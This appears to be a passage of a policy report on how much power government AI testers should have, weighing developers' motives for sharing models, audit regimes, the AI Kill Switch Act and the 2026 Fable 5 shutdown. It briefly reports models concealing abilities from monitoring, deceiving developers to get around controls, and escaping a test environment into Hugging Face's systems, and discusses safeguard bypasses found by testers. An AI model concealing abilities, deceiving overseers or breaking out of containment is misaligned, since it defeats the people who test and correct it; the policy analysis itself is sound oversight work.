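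There are less flattering explanations for the companies' support. The Next Web argues that well-resourced frontier developers already do everything on OpenAI's September list, so a large company could comply easily while a smaller one would have to build a new department. This criticism fits the testing and reporting rules better than the "shared safety bars", which could stop a large developer as well as a small one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern in the American states, where modest rules that mirror industry practice became law and the most demanding proposals made little progress. But a company that wants to burden its rivals also needs a rule that binds them, so this motive gives it no more reason to volunteer than concern about safety does.

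A developer's promise to obey a government tester's ruling while its rivals remained free to ignore one would be better evidence against the fear. Neither company makes that promise in these proposals. Lehane comes nearest, saying that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and that it will work with other frontier developers on common standards "with or without government support". OpenAI would decide for itself, under its own safety policy, whether its safeguards were sufficient. The common standards might eventually bind most of the industry by agreement, but a developer could still refuse to join, or could leave later.

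The companies' support is, however, evidence against a different prediction, that developers would fight any legal duty to submit to testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for such a duty in the US, and Anthropic has accepted that findings could stop a deployment. That makes compulsory testing look more achievable than it did when developers offered only voluntary commitments. It also makes the order of reform important, because a government that lets its tester judge whether models have crossed capability lines before it can compel access gives developers a reason to withhold their models while they still can. Compelling access first, or introducing both powers together, avoids that problem.

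## The view that one body should test and another should judge

A compromise between these views would leave UK AISI and CAISI as advisers and give the power to rule on capability lines to a regulator, a minister or a licensed auditor. Its supporters hope that developers will keep giving the testers access to their models if the testers can't delay a launch, and that the separate decision-maker will be able to delay one on the public's behalf.

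Separating testing from judging has advantages unrelated to access. The tester can go on reporting uncertain results as uncertain, while the judge weighs matters outside the tester's expertise, such as the harm a delay would cause. A developer can also appeal the ruling without having to discredit the people who ran the test.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar separation in other industries. The developer of a system writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A reviewer checks the safety case, and a decision-maker then approves or rejects the system. In some cases one regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

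Whether separating testing from judging would protect access to AI models depends on where the tester's findings go. UK AISI's finding in the earlier example, that a model can take over a simulated company network, would have very different effects depending on how the two roles are separated.

### The tester passes its findings to a regulator

Suppose UK AISI sends its report to the developer and to a new regulator on the same day. The regulator hears the developer's response, decides the model has crossed the capability line, and orders a two-month delay. UK AISI has made no ruling, but the developer has lost two months because it gave UK AISI access to the model.

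The developer therefore has almost as much reason to fear the tester as it would if the tester also did the judging. If the regulator always follows the tester, the developer's average loss is still the six days of sales worked out earlier. If the regulator rejects one adverse finding in three, the loss falls to four days. Separation reduces the average loss from lending a model only if the regulator sometimes disagrees with the tester, and a regulator without a laboratory will seldom have good grounds to disagree.

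Britain already has half of this design, since UK AISI's founding paper allows it to share findings with regulators. If Parliament gave one of those regulators power over releases, UK AISI's reports could delay a launch without any change to its own remit.

A minister could be the judge instead. Ministers answer to voters, but a developer might worry that a ruling was based more on politics than on the test. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, describes American oversight as ad hoc governance in which the White House "ultimately calls the shots". CAISI's parent department, Commerce, also controls exports, so a finding about an American developer's model may reach officials with the power to act on it.

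Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases when they deploy frontier models, without formal power to penalise developers or restrict deployment. Regulators would gain practice in reviewing safety cases, and governments would add enforcement powers only if evidence emerged that future models posed serious risk.

In the example, the regulator would read about the network attack and the launch would go ahead. The developer would have nothing to fear for this model, but it might worry about the next one, because an alarming safety case is the kind of evidence that would justify new powers. A developer that thinks ahead therefore has a reason to keep alarming findings out of its early submissions. The proposal makes safety cases compulsory, but the developer could avoid a voluntary test that might produce such findings.

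### The tester keeps its findings confidential

In another design, UK AISI reports its findings only to the developer. The regulator has to order its own test, using a legal power to get the model, and can rule only on what that test shows.

The developer now has very little to fear from UK AISI. It may even want the test more than it does today, because UK AISI's test lets it prepare privately for the one that counts. In the example, the developer learns about the network attack before the regulator does and can start work on safeguards immediately.

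The regulator is worse off, because its team starts from scratch and may not find the attack. If it has a 50% chance of reproducing UK AISI's result, then half the time it will clear a model that UK AISI's staff know is over the line, and those staff will have to stay silent while the model launches.

Strict confidentiality would also stop the warnings that UK AISI now gives the security agencies. If the law made an exception for the agencies, they would have to keep the findings from the regulator.

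Duplicate testing is also expensive. Sexton, who put CAISI's budget at $15 million in August, called that too small to assess models systematically, and a country that underfunds one laboratory is unlikely to fund a second. The regulator could save money by testing only suspicious models, but its best source of tips would be the tester. Developers would soon notice if the regulator's orders often followed the tester's visits.

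### Test results in the AI Kill Switch Act

A law can instead limit what officials may do about events that occur in a test, whoever learns of them. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill also known as H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system after a "covered incident", such as a model concealing an ability from a monitoring mechanism. The bill defines these incidents as ones that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so events in a test would not trigger this power. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

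If a model hides its skill at network attacks from the monitoring software during ordinary use, the developer must report it within 15 days. The department can order a shutdown, and defying the order can cost up to $20 million a day. The same behavior in a structured test is not a reportable incident and gives no ground for an emergency order.

The exclusion therefore works as a safe harbour, a rule that a test result won't be used to penalise the developer. This makes sense because otherwise the developer that looked hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report, and a developer could keep a clean record by not looking.

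A developer would be safe from having a test result treated as an incident, but the result could still have consequences. Under the bill, the department must consider graduated measures when it writes its rules, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities and suspending it. These would apply on "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, and a test result showing that a model can take over a network could well be such evidence. The department could also subpoena documents, which might include a tester's report.

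In another respect, the exclusion protects too much. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* says an identical event apparently wouldn't trigger the emergency power, because it began in a test. The bill's sponsors nonetheless cited the breach when they announced the bill. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the drafters probably didn't have this case in mind.

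The department might still argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models got out of the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and a test no longer fits that description once its models are inside another company's systems. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could rely on that phrase. A better exclusion would cover only what a model does inside the test environment, which would protect findings without excusing harm to outsiders.

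The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, has a narrower exclusion. Developers must report several kinds of critical safety incident, but the act makes an exception for tests for only one kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and the test must be "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model caused someone's death after its developer lost control of it, the developer would have to report it even if it happened during a test. The act also doesn't count giving a model to an outside evaluator as deployment, so lending a model for testing doesn't trigger the reports that a developer must publish at launch.

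H.R. 9917 was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, its lead sponsor, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. He will then join the House Democratic leadership, so the idea may well return if the bill fails.

### Private auditors judge compliance

Government could also leave the judging to private auditors. UK AISI and CAISI would measure what models can do, and the auditors would decide whether developers had met their obligations.

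Illinois comes closest to this. From 2028, its act requires developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, though the developer may insist that auditors read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and describes any material deviations. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

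Now suppose CAISI makes the network finding while testing an American developer's model and tells the developer. The developer launches on schedule. Months later, the auditor reads the file and checks the model against the developer's published safety framework, because the act lets each developer define its own capability thresholds. If the developer promised in the framework to add safeguards for any model that could take over a company network, and added none, the auditor reports a deviation. If the developer set the threshold at a large, well-defended network and CAISI tested the model on a small one, the developer has complied.

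So the auditor judges whether a developer kept its commitments, and someone else would have to judge whether those commitments were good enough. Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to also explain why following the framework would keep the risk acceptable. An auditor who had to assess that explanation could object to a threshold that was too high. Senator Cantwell's plan would instead have NIST write the standards that auditors apply.

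Under this design, the developer's risk in working with CAISI is that CAISI's report will end up in the auditor's file. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in enforcement or litigation. But the penalties are small. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The smallest developer that must have an audit earns over $500 million a year, so a first fine would take at most 0.2% of its revenue. A finding that can't delay a launch and might lead to a fine of that size shouldn't deter many developers from giving CAISI access to a model, but it won't do much to deter a dangerous launch either.

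Another weakness is that the auditor may not be independent. The audit provision doesn't prevent a developer that dislikes one year's report from hiring a different firm the next. A California law enacted in September 2026 requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor who breaks the rules can lose the registration and be referred to the attorney general.

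Legislators weakened the California bill before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit. The law governs who may audit but doesn't itself require frontier developers to commission audits. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

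The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for auditors, but no public body judges the results. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which must see that the company fixes any problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method.

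Under the accord, an auditor might confirm that the developer's monitoring would miss the network attack, and the board committee would have to get the monitoring fixed. The accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government. Meta signed, although it wasn't among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. Its decision fits the idea that companies accept outside scrutiny more readily when the results stay inside the company, though it's hard to refuse an invitation from the president, whatever the terms.

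Congress may block state audits. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on third-party audits, Broadband Breakfast reports. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. If the original wording passes, it could end the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

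### Getting findings to the judge without losing the models

The main objection to separating the two jobs is that developers will treat the tester as the judge if its findings reach the judge, and the judge will rule without the best evidence if they don't. Private audits reduce this problem mainly by making the judgment come late and have little consequence for developers, which gives up most of what supporters of binding tests want.

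One reply is to delay the transfer. UK AISI could tell the developer at once and the regulator 30 days later, with a note of what the developer had fixed. This works for flaws that a developer can repair in a month, such as a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, because by the time the regulator reads about the flaw, there may be no reason to hold up the launch. The delay doesn't work if the launch is a week away, unless the law also makes the developer wait, and it doesn't help with a danger that nobody knows how to fix.

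Another reply is that the tester could report only findings above a set threshold of seriousness and keep the rest confidential. That would spare developers inspections and awkward questions over small flaws, which probably make up most of what testers find. But it would barely reduce the six-day average loss, because the findings that lead to delays are the ones above the threshold. Someone also has to decide whether a finding is serious enough to report, and if the tester decides, it is judging a capability line. Fixing the qualifying test scores in advance would reduce that discretion but not remove it, since testers would still choose how hard to try to draw out a model's capabilities.

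A law could also let the regulator see everything but restrict how it used the findings, much as aviation keeps some safety reports apart from enforcement. It might let the regulator order safeguards or a delay, but not fine the developer for what the test revealed. This would help a developer that fears punishment for past mistakes, such as missing the network attack in its own tests, but not one that fears a delay. A stricter rule could let the regulator use the tester's report to plan its own test, but not as the basis for a ruling. The regulator's team would then know to try the network attack first, which would solve most of the evidence problem, but the developer would still face a delay if the attack worked again.

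Only the delayed transfer substantially reduces the cost of lending a dangerous model. In the earlier example, a careless rival refused to lend its model because a test was worth 20 days of sales and its average loss from lending was 30 days. If it could fix half of the likely problems before the regulator heard about them, its average loss would fall to 15 days and it would lend the model. If it could fix none, it would still refuse, even though the tester had no power to rule.

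## Why developers share their models

No developer has published how much a test is worth to it, and the earlier examples used an invented figure of 20 days of sales. The available evidence is what developers say they gain from testing and how they behaved between 2023 and May 2026, when both testers could only advise.

### Six motives

Developers and their critics have suggested six motives for sharing models. These motives lead to different predictions about what would happen if a tester could delay a launch.

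| Motive | What the developer gains | If the tester could delay a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Government knowledge | Testers with classified information and skills it can't buy | Access continues, unless a less threatening agency offers the same knowledge |
| Security fixes | A list of flaws to repair before attackers find them | Access continues for flaws it can repair and shrinks for dangers it can't |
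| Reputation | The right to say that a government tested the model | Developers that expect to pass stay; others leave if nobody will notice |
| Government custom | A better chance of selling to public agencies | Access continues where the government is a big enough customer |
| Fear of a harsher law | An argument that legislation is unnecessary | Access shrinks, because part of the harsher law has arrived |
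| Relief from state law | Federal protection from state rules | Access continues if the relief arrives and is worth more than the delays |

The table leaves out a tester's lack of power because it isn't a motive for sharing. It means a developer has little to lose from a test, but doesn't give the developer a reason to agree to a test it has no use for.

Of developers' motives for sharing models, fear of a harsher law creates the most difficulty for people who want to give testers more power, because a developer that shares its models to show that legislation is unnecessary has less reason to share them once a government has legislated. The government could preserve this motive by threatening a harsher measure, such as compulsory access, but only if developers believed the threat.

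Neither institute has ever had the power to rule on capability lines. Their histories can show whether developers shared models freely with testers that lacked this power, but not directly what developers do when a tester gains it.

### Bletchley and the first refusals

According to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, the prime minister announced in June 2023 that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had promised to give British researchers early access to new models. The British government had not yet set up the institute.

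The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the Bletchley Park summit that November, lists ten companies that recognised the importance of working with governments to test the next generation of models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The participants shared an "ambition" to put this into practice. The statement does not explicitly oblige any company to hand over a model before release.

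People nonetheless drew broad conclusions from the summit. The UK government announced a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for the safety of frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give UK AISI pre-release access to their latest models.

In April 2024 the news site Politico reported that most of this access hadn't happened. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with UK AISI before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

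UK AISI denied reports that companies had failed to cooperate, as Araujo and colleagues note. But its *Fourth progress report* (2024), from the following month, gives an account similar to Politico's. The institute said it had tested "a frontier model" before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies, but it didn't name the model or the companies. Testing one model is consistent with only one developer having shared a model, though the institute may have had other tests under way that it couldn't discuss.

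If the Politico report was roughly right, a tester's lack of power was not enough to secure access. UK AISI had no power to delay Claude 3's release, and it still didn't get the model beforehand. But a more powerful institute might have got even less access.

There are several possible reasons why developers held back:

- UK AISI had little to offer. When its chair arrived in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, but most of them were new.
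- The threat of British legislation was weak. In the same progress report, the institute warned that premature regulation could damage innovation.
- The wording of the Bletchley statement gave American companies some cover. It describes governments' role as ensuring external tests of models "developed within their countries", which would cover Google DeepMind in London more naturally than OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco.
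- Testing before release takes time and staff even when the tester can't block anything, which may be what Clark meant by difficult.

The record doesn't show which reason mattered most. But in each case, developers had too little to gain from sharing their models or faced too much practical trouble, and making the tester weaker would not have solved either problem.

### The agreements of 2024

Anthropic gave UK AISI its next prominent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release in June 2024, and the institute shared the results with its American counterpart. UK AISI had the same power as it had at the time of Claude 3, but it had more staff and more practice, and Anthropic had just had some bad publicity. Anthropic's change therefore fits at least three of the motives.

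OpenAI offered the American institute early access that summer. *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing* connects the offer with criticism of the company's safety record. That criticism had grown after the New York Times reported on a 2023 security breach that OpenAI hadn't made public. A company facing such criticism clearly benefits from government testing, whether or not the tests find anything.

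On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US institute that were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California (Bloomberg Government, 2024, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*). That timing is consistent with the companies sharing their models because they feared a harsher law, a motive they would be unlikely to mention in public statements.

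California's governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047, a month later. OpenAI still let the American and British institutes jointly test its o1 model before releasing it on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. So fear of that bill can't have been OpenAI's only reason to cooperate. It may have expected more bills, which did follow.

### OpenAI's offer of testing for legal relief

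When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed in March 2025 that developers work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute (Lehane, 2025). In exchange, the government would give developers relief from the 781 AI-related state bills that Lehane had counted so far that year.

The other inducements he proposed included classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to federal contracts, including national security work, and government protection for the information companies shared. One company's proposal therefore contains four of the six motives in the table: government knowledge, government business, relief from state law, and something close to fear of a harsher law, since his example of a state rule to avoid is SB 1047.

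In an interview in Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said that "part of the incentive" for sharing models should be that companies "don't have to go through the state stuff". Just Security found that federal pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law, was also a common theme in other companies' submissions to the White House.

The proposal is good evidence of what OpenAI hoped to get in return for access, but weak evidence that it would have refused access if it got nothing. OpenAI had signed its agreement with the US institute seven months earlier and had already shared o1, both without any relief from state laws. The Commerce Department also could not have granted the main request, since OpenAI notes in its submission that overriding state laws takes an act of Congress.

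By July 2026 the relief still hadn't arrived, and California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier safety laws. Lehane (2026) adjusted the request in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, encouraging states to pass laws that mirrored one another and asking them to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. He also presented federal testing as a way to get advanced models to government and other trusted users more quickly.

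There's no sign that OpenAI became less interested in federal testing during 16 months without relief from state law. Its interest should have declined if that relief had been its main motive. But OpenAI may still have hoped for relief, because Congress was still discussing a federal framework, and a company negotiating over a law has a reason to look cooperative until the vote.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

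By April 2024, Google DeepMind was the only developer that had reportedly shared a model with UK AISI before releasing it. A year later, it faced a similar complaint.

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, Google issued a statement that didn't answer the question. Google had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to disclose whether outside organisations, including government institutes, took part in testing its models. It published a six-page safety document three weeks after the release, and a longer one in late June.

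In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's reply that its models undergo checks by UK AISI and "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The reply gives no date for the test, but Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

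By Google's own account, it released a leading model before UK AISI saw it. UK AISI still had no power over the launch and was much more skilled than in early 2024, but neither fact guaranteed it early access. The most likely explanation is that Google was in a hurry. It was claiming to lead its competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry tests, and in a close race even a two-week wait for an adviser can set a developer back.

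The case also shows that reputation is a weak incentive to share models when access is confidential. For five months outsiders could not establish whether Google had shared the model in time, so its reputation suffered little for not having done so. Google answered after the lawmakers' letter, and it later gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3. Embarrassment may have contributed to that decision, though Google could have planned to share Gemini 3 anyway.

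### The security work of 2025

The best evidence that developers benefit technically from government testing comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 September 2025, each company published an account of what the British and American institutes had found in its systems and what it had done about the findings.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities. They at first thought neither was exploitable, but then combined the two with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

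UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. Starting in May 2025, its staff attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI built special versions of the system for the testers and turned off the process that would normally have banned their accounts.

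Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests, and had direct access to the classifiers' scores. The testers found an attack that worked so broadly that Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

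Both companies wrote these descriptions themselves and chose what to include, so their actions are more persuasive than their praise for the partnership. A company that wanted only a government's name in its safety documents could have offered an ordinary account and a few days of testing, without building custom configurations, holding weekly meetings for months or redesigning its defences. The AI Security Institute confirmed that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

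The political timing is also evidence against fear of federal law as the main motive. Access deepened in 2025 even though developers had less to fear from the federal government than in 2024, because President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI and signalled a hands-off approach. However, Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the companies' "cosier relationships" with testers as part of an effort to avoid strict American and British rules. State legislators were also still giving developers reason to worry.

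This evidence is limited mainly by the kind of work it covers, which matters to anyone deciding whether to give a tester more power. Most of the findings concerned safeguards, and OpenAI could repair the worst problem in a day. A developer could be eager for that kind of help and still not want a tester to rule on a danger that nobody knows how to fix. OpenAI's biological work with UK AISI also wasn't tied to a single launch, so it could continue while the company cut back on tests just before a release.

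### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's findings came out six days after the announcement.

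Neither Japan's institute nor the EU's AI Office got Mythos. Japan's institute has no regulatory powers, as Araujo and colleagues found in 2024, so lacking such powers evidently wasn't enough to get access. The AI Office does regulate, and its lack of access fits the idea that regulatory power makes developers less willing to share their models. But it also fits the simpler idea that Anthropic went to the testers with the most skill in cyberattack. One developer's choice about one model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

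On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company signed because CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complemented the company's own tests, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Google declined to comment further.

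Developers had other possible motives. Mythos had alarmed governments, banks and utility companies over the previous month, and the White House was considering a review of new models that some reports described as mandatory. By signing a voluntary agreement that week, a developer could show that compulsion was unnecessary and stay on good terms with the government, a very large customer. NIST announced at the same time that CAISI was now industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, which is close to the single "front door" that OpenAI had requested in 2025.

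### Motives that the record can't separate

American government contracts and relief from state law can't fully explain why developers share their models, unless developers treat the US and UK institutes as a package. UK AISI can't exempt anyone from American state law, and the British government buys far less than the American one. UK AISI still got deep access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 and to Mythos in 2026, although Anthropic later kept Mythos 5.1 from it. Developers may treat the two institutes as a package to some extent. When the US institute signed its first agreements, NIST said it would work closely with its British partner on feedback to the companies.

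Government knowledge and security fixes are harder to separate because the same testers usually supply both. The difference would matter a great deal if a tester gained power, because developers can get much of their security testing elsewhere. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find flaws. If developers mainly want fixes from UK AISI and CAISI, they could replace either institute with private firms, though probably at some loss of quality.

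Developers can't hire a private firm to tell them nuclear secrets, but they may not need a model tester for that either. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Anthropic could presumably continue that work even if it stopped giving CAISI access to its models.

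Fear of a harsher law and hope of relief from state law have also led developers to behave the same way so far. Both motives make a developer cooperate while legislators are working on AI legislation, as American legislators have been since 2024. They would lead to different behaviour only if a government offered a trade. A developer that wanted one federal rule instead of fifty state ones might accept a tester's rulings in exchange, while one that wanted no rules would refuse.

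Concern for reputation could partly explain almost every episode, since developers have reason to announce their cooperation and little reason to announce its limits. But it can't explain all the custom engineering work of 2025, because the public wouldn't have noticed if most of that work had never been done.

Most plausibly, developers continue the technical work because they gain security fixes and government knowledge from it, while the threat of legislation influences when they sign agreements. The timing in August 2024 and May 2026 fits this explanation, though two dates could easily be a coincidence. If this is right, a tester that gained the power to rule on whether models had crossed a capability line would probably keep much of its access to safeguards. It would be more likely to lose time with finished models just before launch, when it would need them to make that ruling.

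## What happened in 2026 when findings had consequences

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Anthropic shut both of its models down worldwide as a result. If developers give government testers access to models only because findings have no consequences, they should have started to withdraw that access in the following months.

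### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to defend computer systems.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. It said none had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. Some may have found narrower ones. According to Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords said on 16 June that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had gone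 ahead anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on their defences.

Researchers at Amazon then found another bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with senior officials, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

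The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, Tom's Hardware reports. Sacks said the administration had then acted "reluctantly". Anthropic told the White House in calls that the bypass was fairly simple and that people could get the same results from other models, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

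Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it required a licence before anyone outside the United States, or any foreign national inside the country, could use either model, and that it threatened financial and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

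Some analysts at the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Under the executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier, the agency's director decides which models count as "covered".

On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

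Anthropic has published better evidence than the government on how serious the bypass was. It tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could match the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the answer, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also signed an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions. The government hasn't published a technical case of its own.

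The government's conditions for lifting the order were also unclear. Sacks said he wanted it lifted once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which no change to Fable 5 could achieve. Another source suggested in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that lifting the order might depend on an "attitude fix" by Anthropic. A developer trying to avoid a similar order would have struggled to tell which of these mattered.

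### A finding from Amazon and an order from Commerce

The case only partly shows what would happen if CAISI judged capability lines. A company made the decisive finding, nobody had published a line that Fable 5 could have crossed, and CAISI made no ruling. But the order came from the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, and CAISI was testing Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement at the time.

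CAISI's own work seems to have mattered little. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

This resembles the design in which one body tests and another judges, with Amazon as the tester. Anthropic did not, at least in public, start to avoid Amazon for supplying the findings, which was the worry about that design. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.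 Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. A scale like this could supply one, and would make an order such as June's easier to predict.

Anthropic also had little reason to avoid CAISI. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a similar order at 10% and expects it to last 18 days. Its average loss is 1.8 days of sales, but it runs most of that risk by releasing the model at all. Lending the model to CAISI adds only the risk that CAISI's test leads to an order that would not otherwise have been issued. If Amazon or another customer is likely to find the same flaw and call the White House, that extra risk may be close to zero.

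Refusing CAISI access might even have hurt Anthropic. The company reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A developer arguing with one part of the government benefits when another part has examined the model and can vouch for it. It is unclear how much CAISI's opinion helped to end the order, since the earlier tests hadn't prevented it.

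After the order, Anthropic offered the US government more access. It promised designated government partners "expanded early access" to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised computing power for the government evaluators' research and staff to work beside them. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

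This is the opposite of what the first view predicts, although Anthropic made these promises while trying to get two products back on sale. The company objected to how the government had used its power, but on the day of the order it repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

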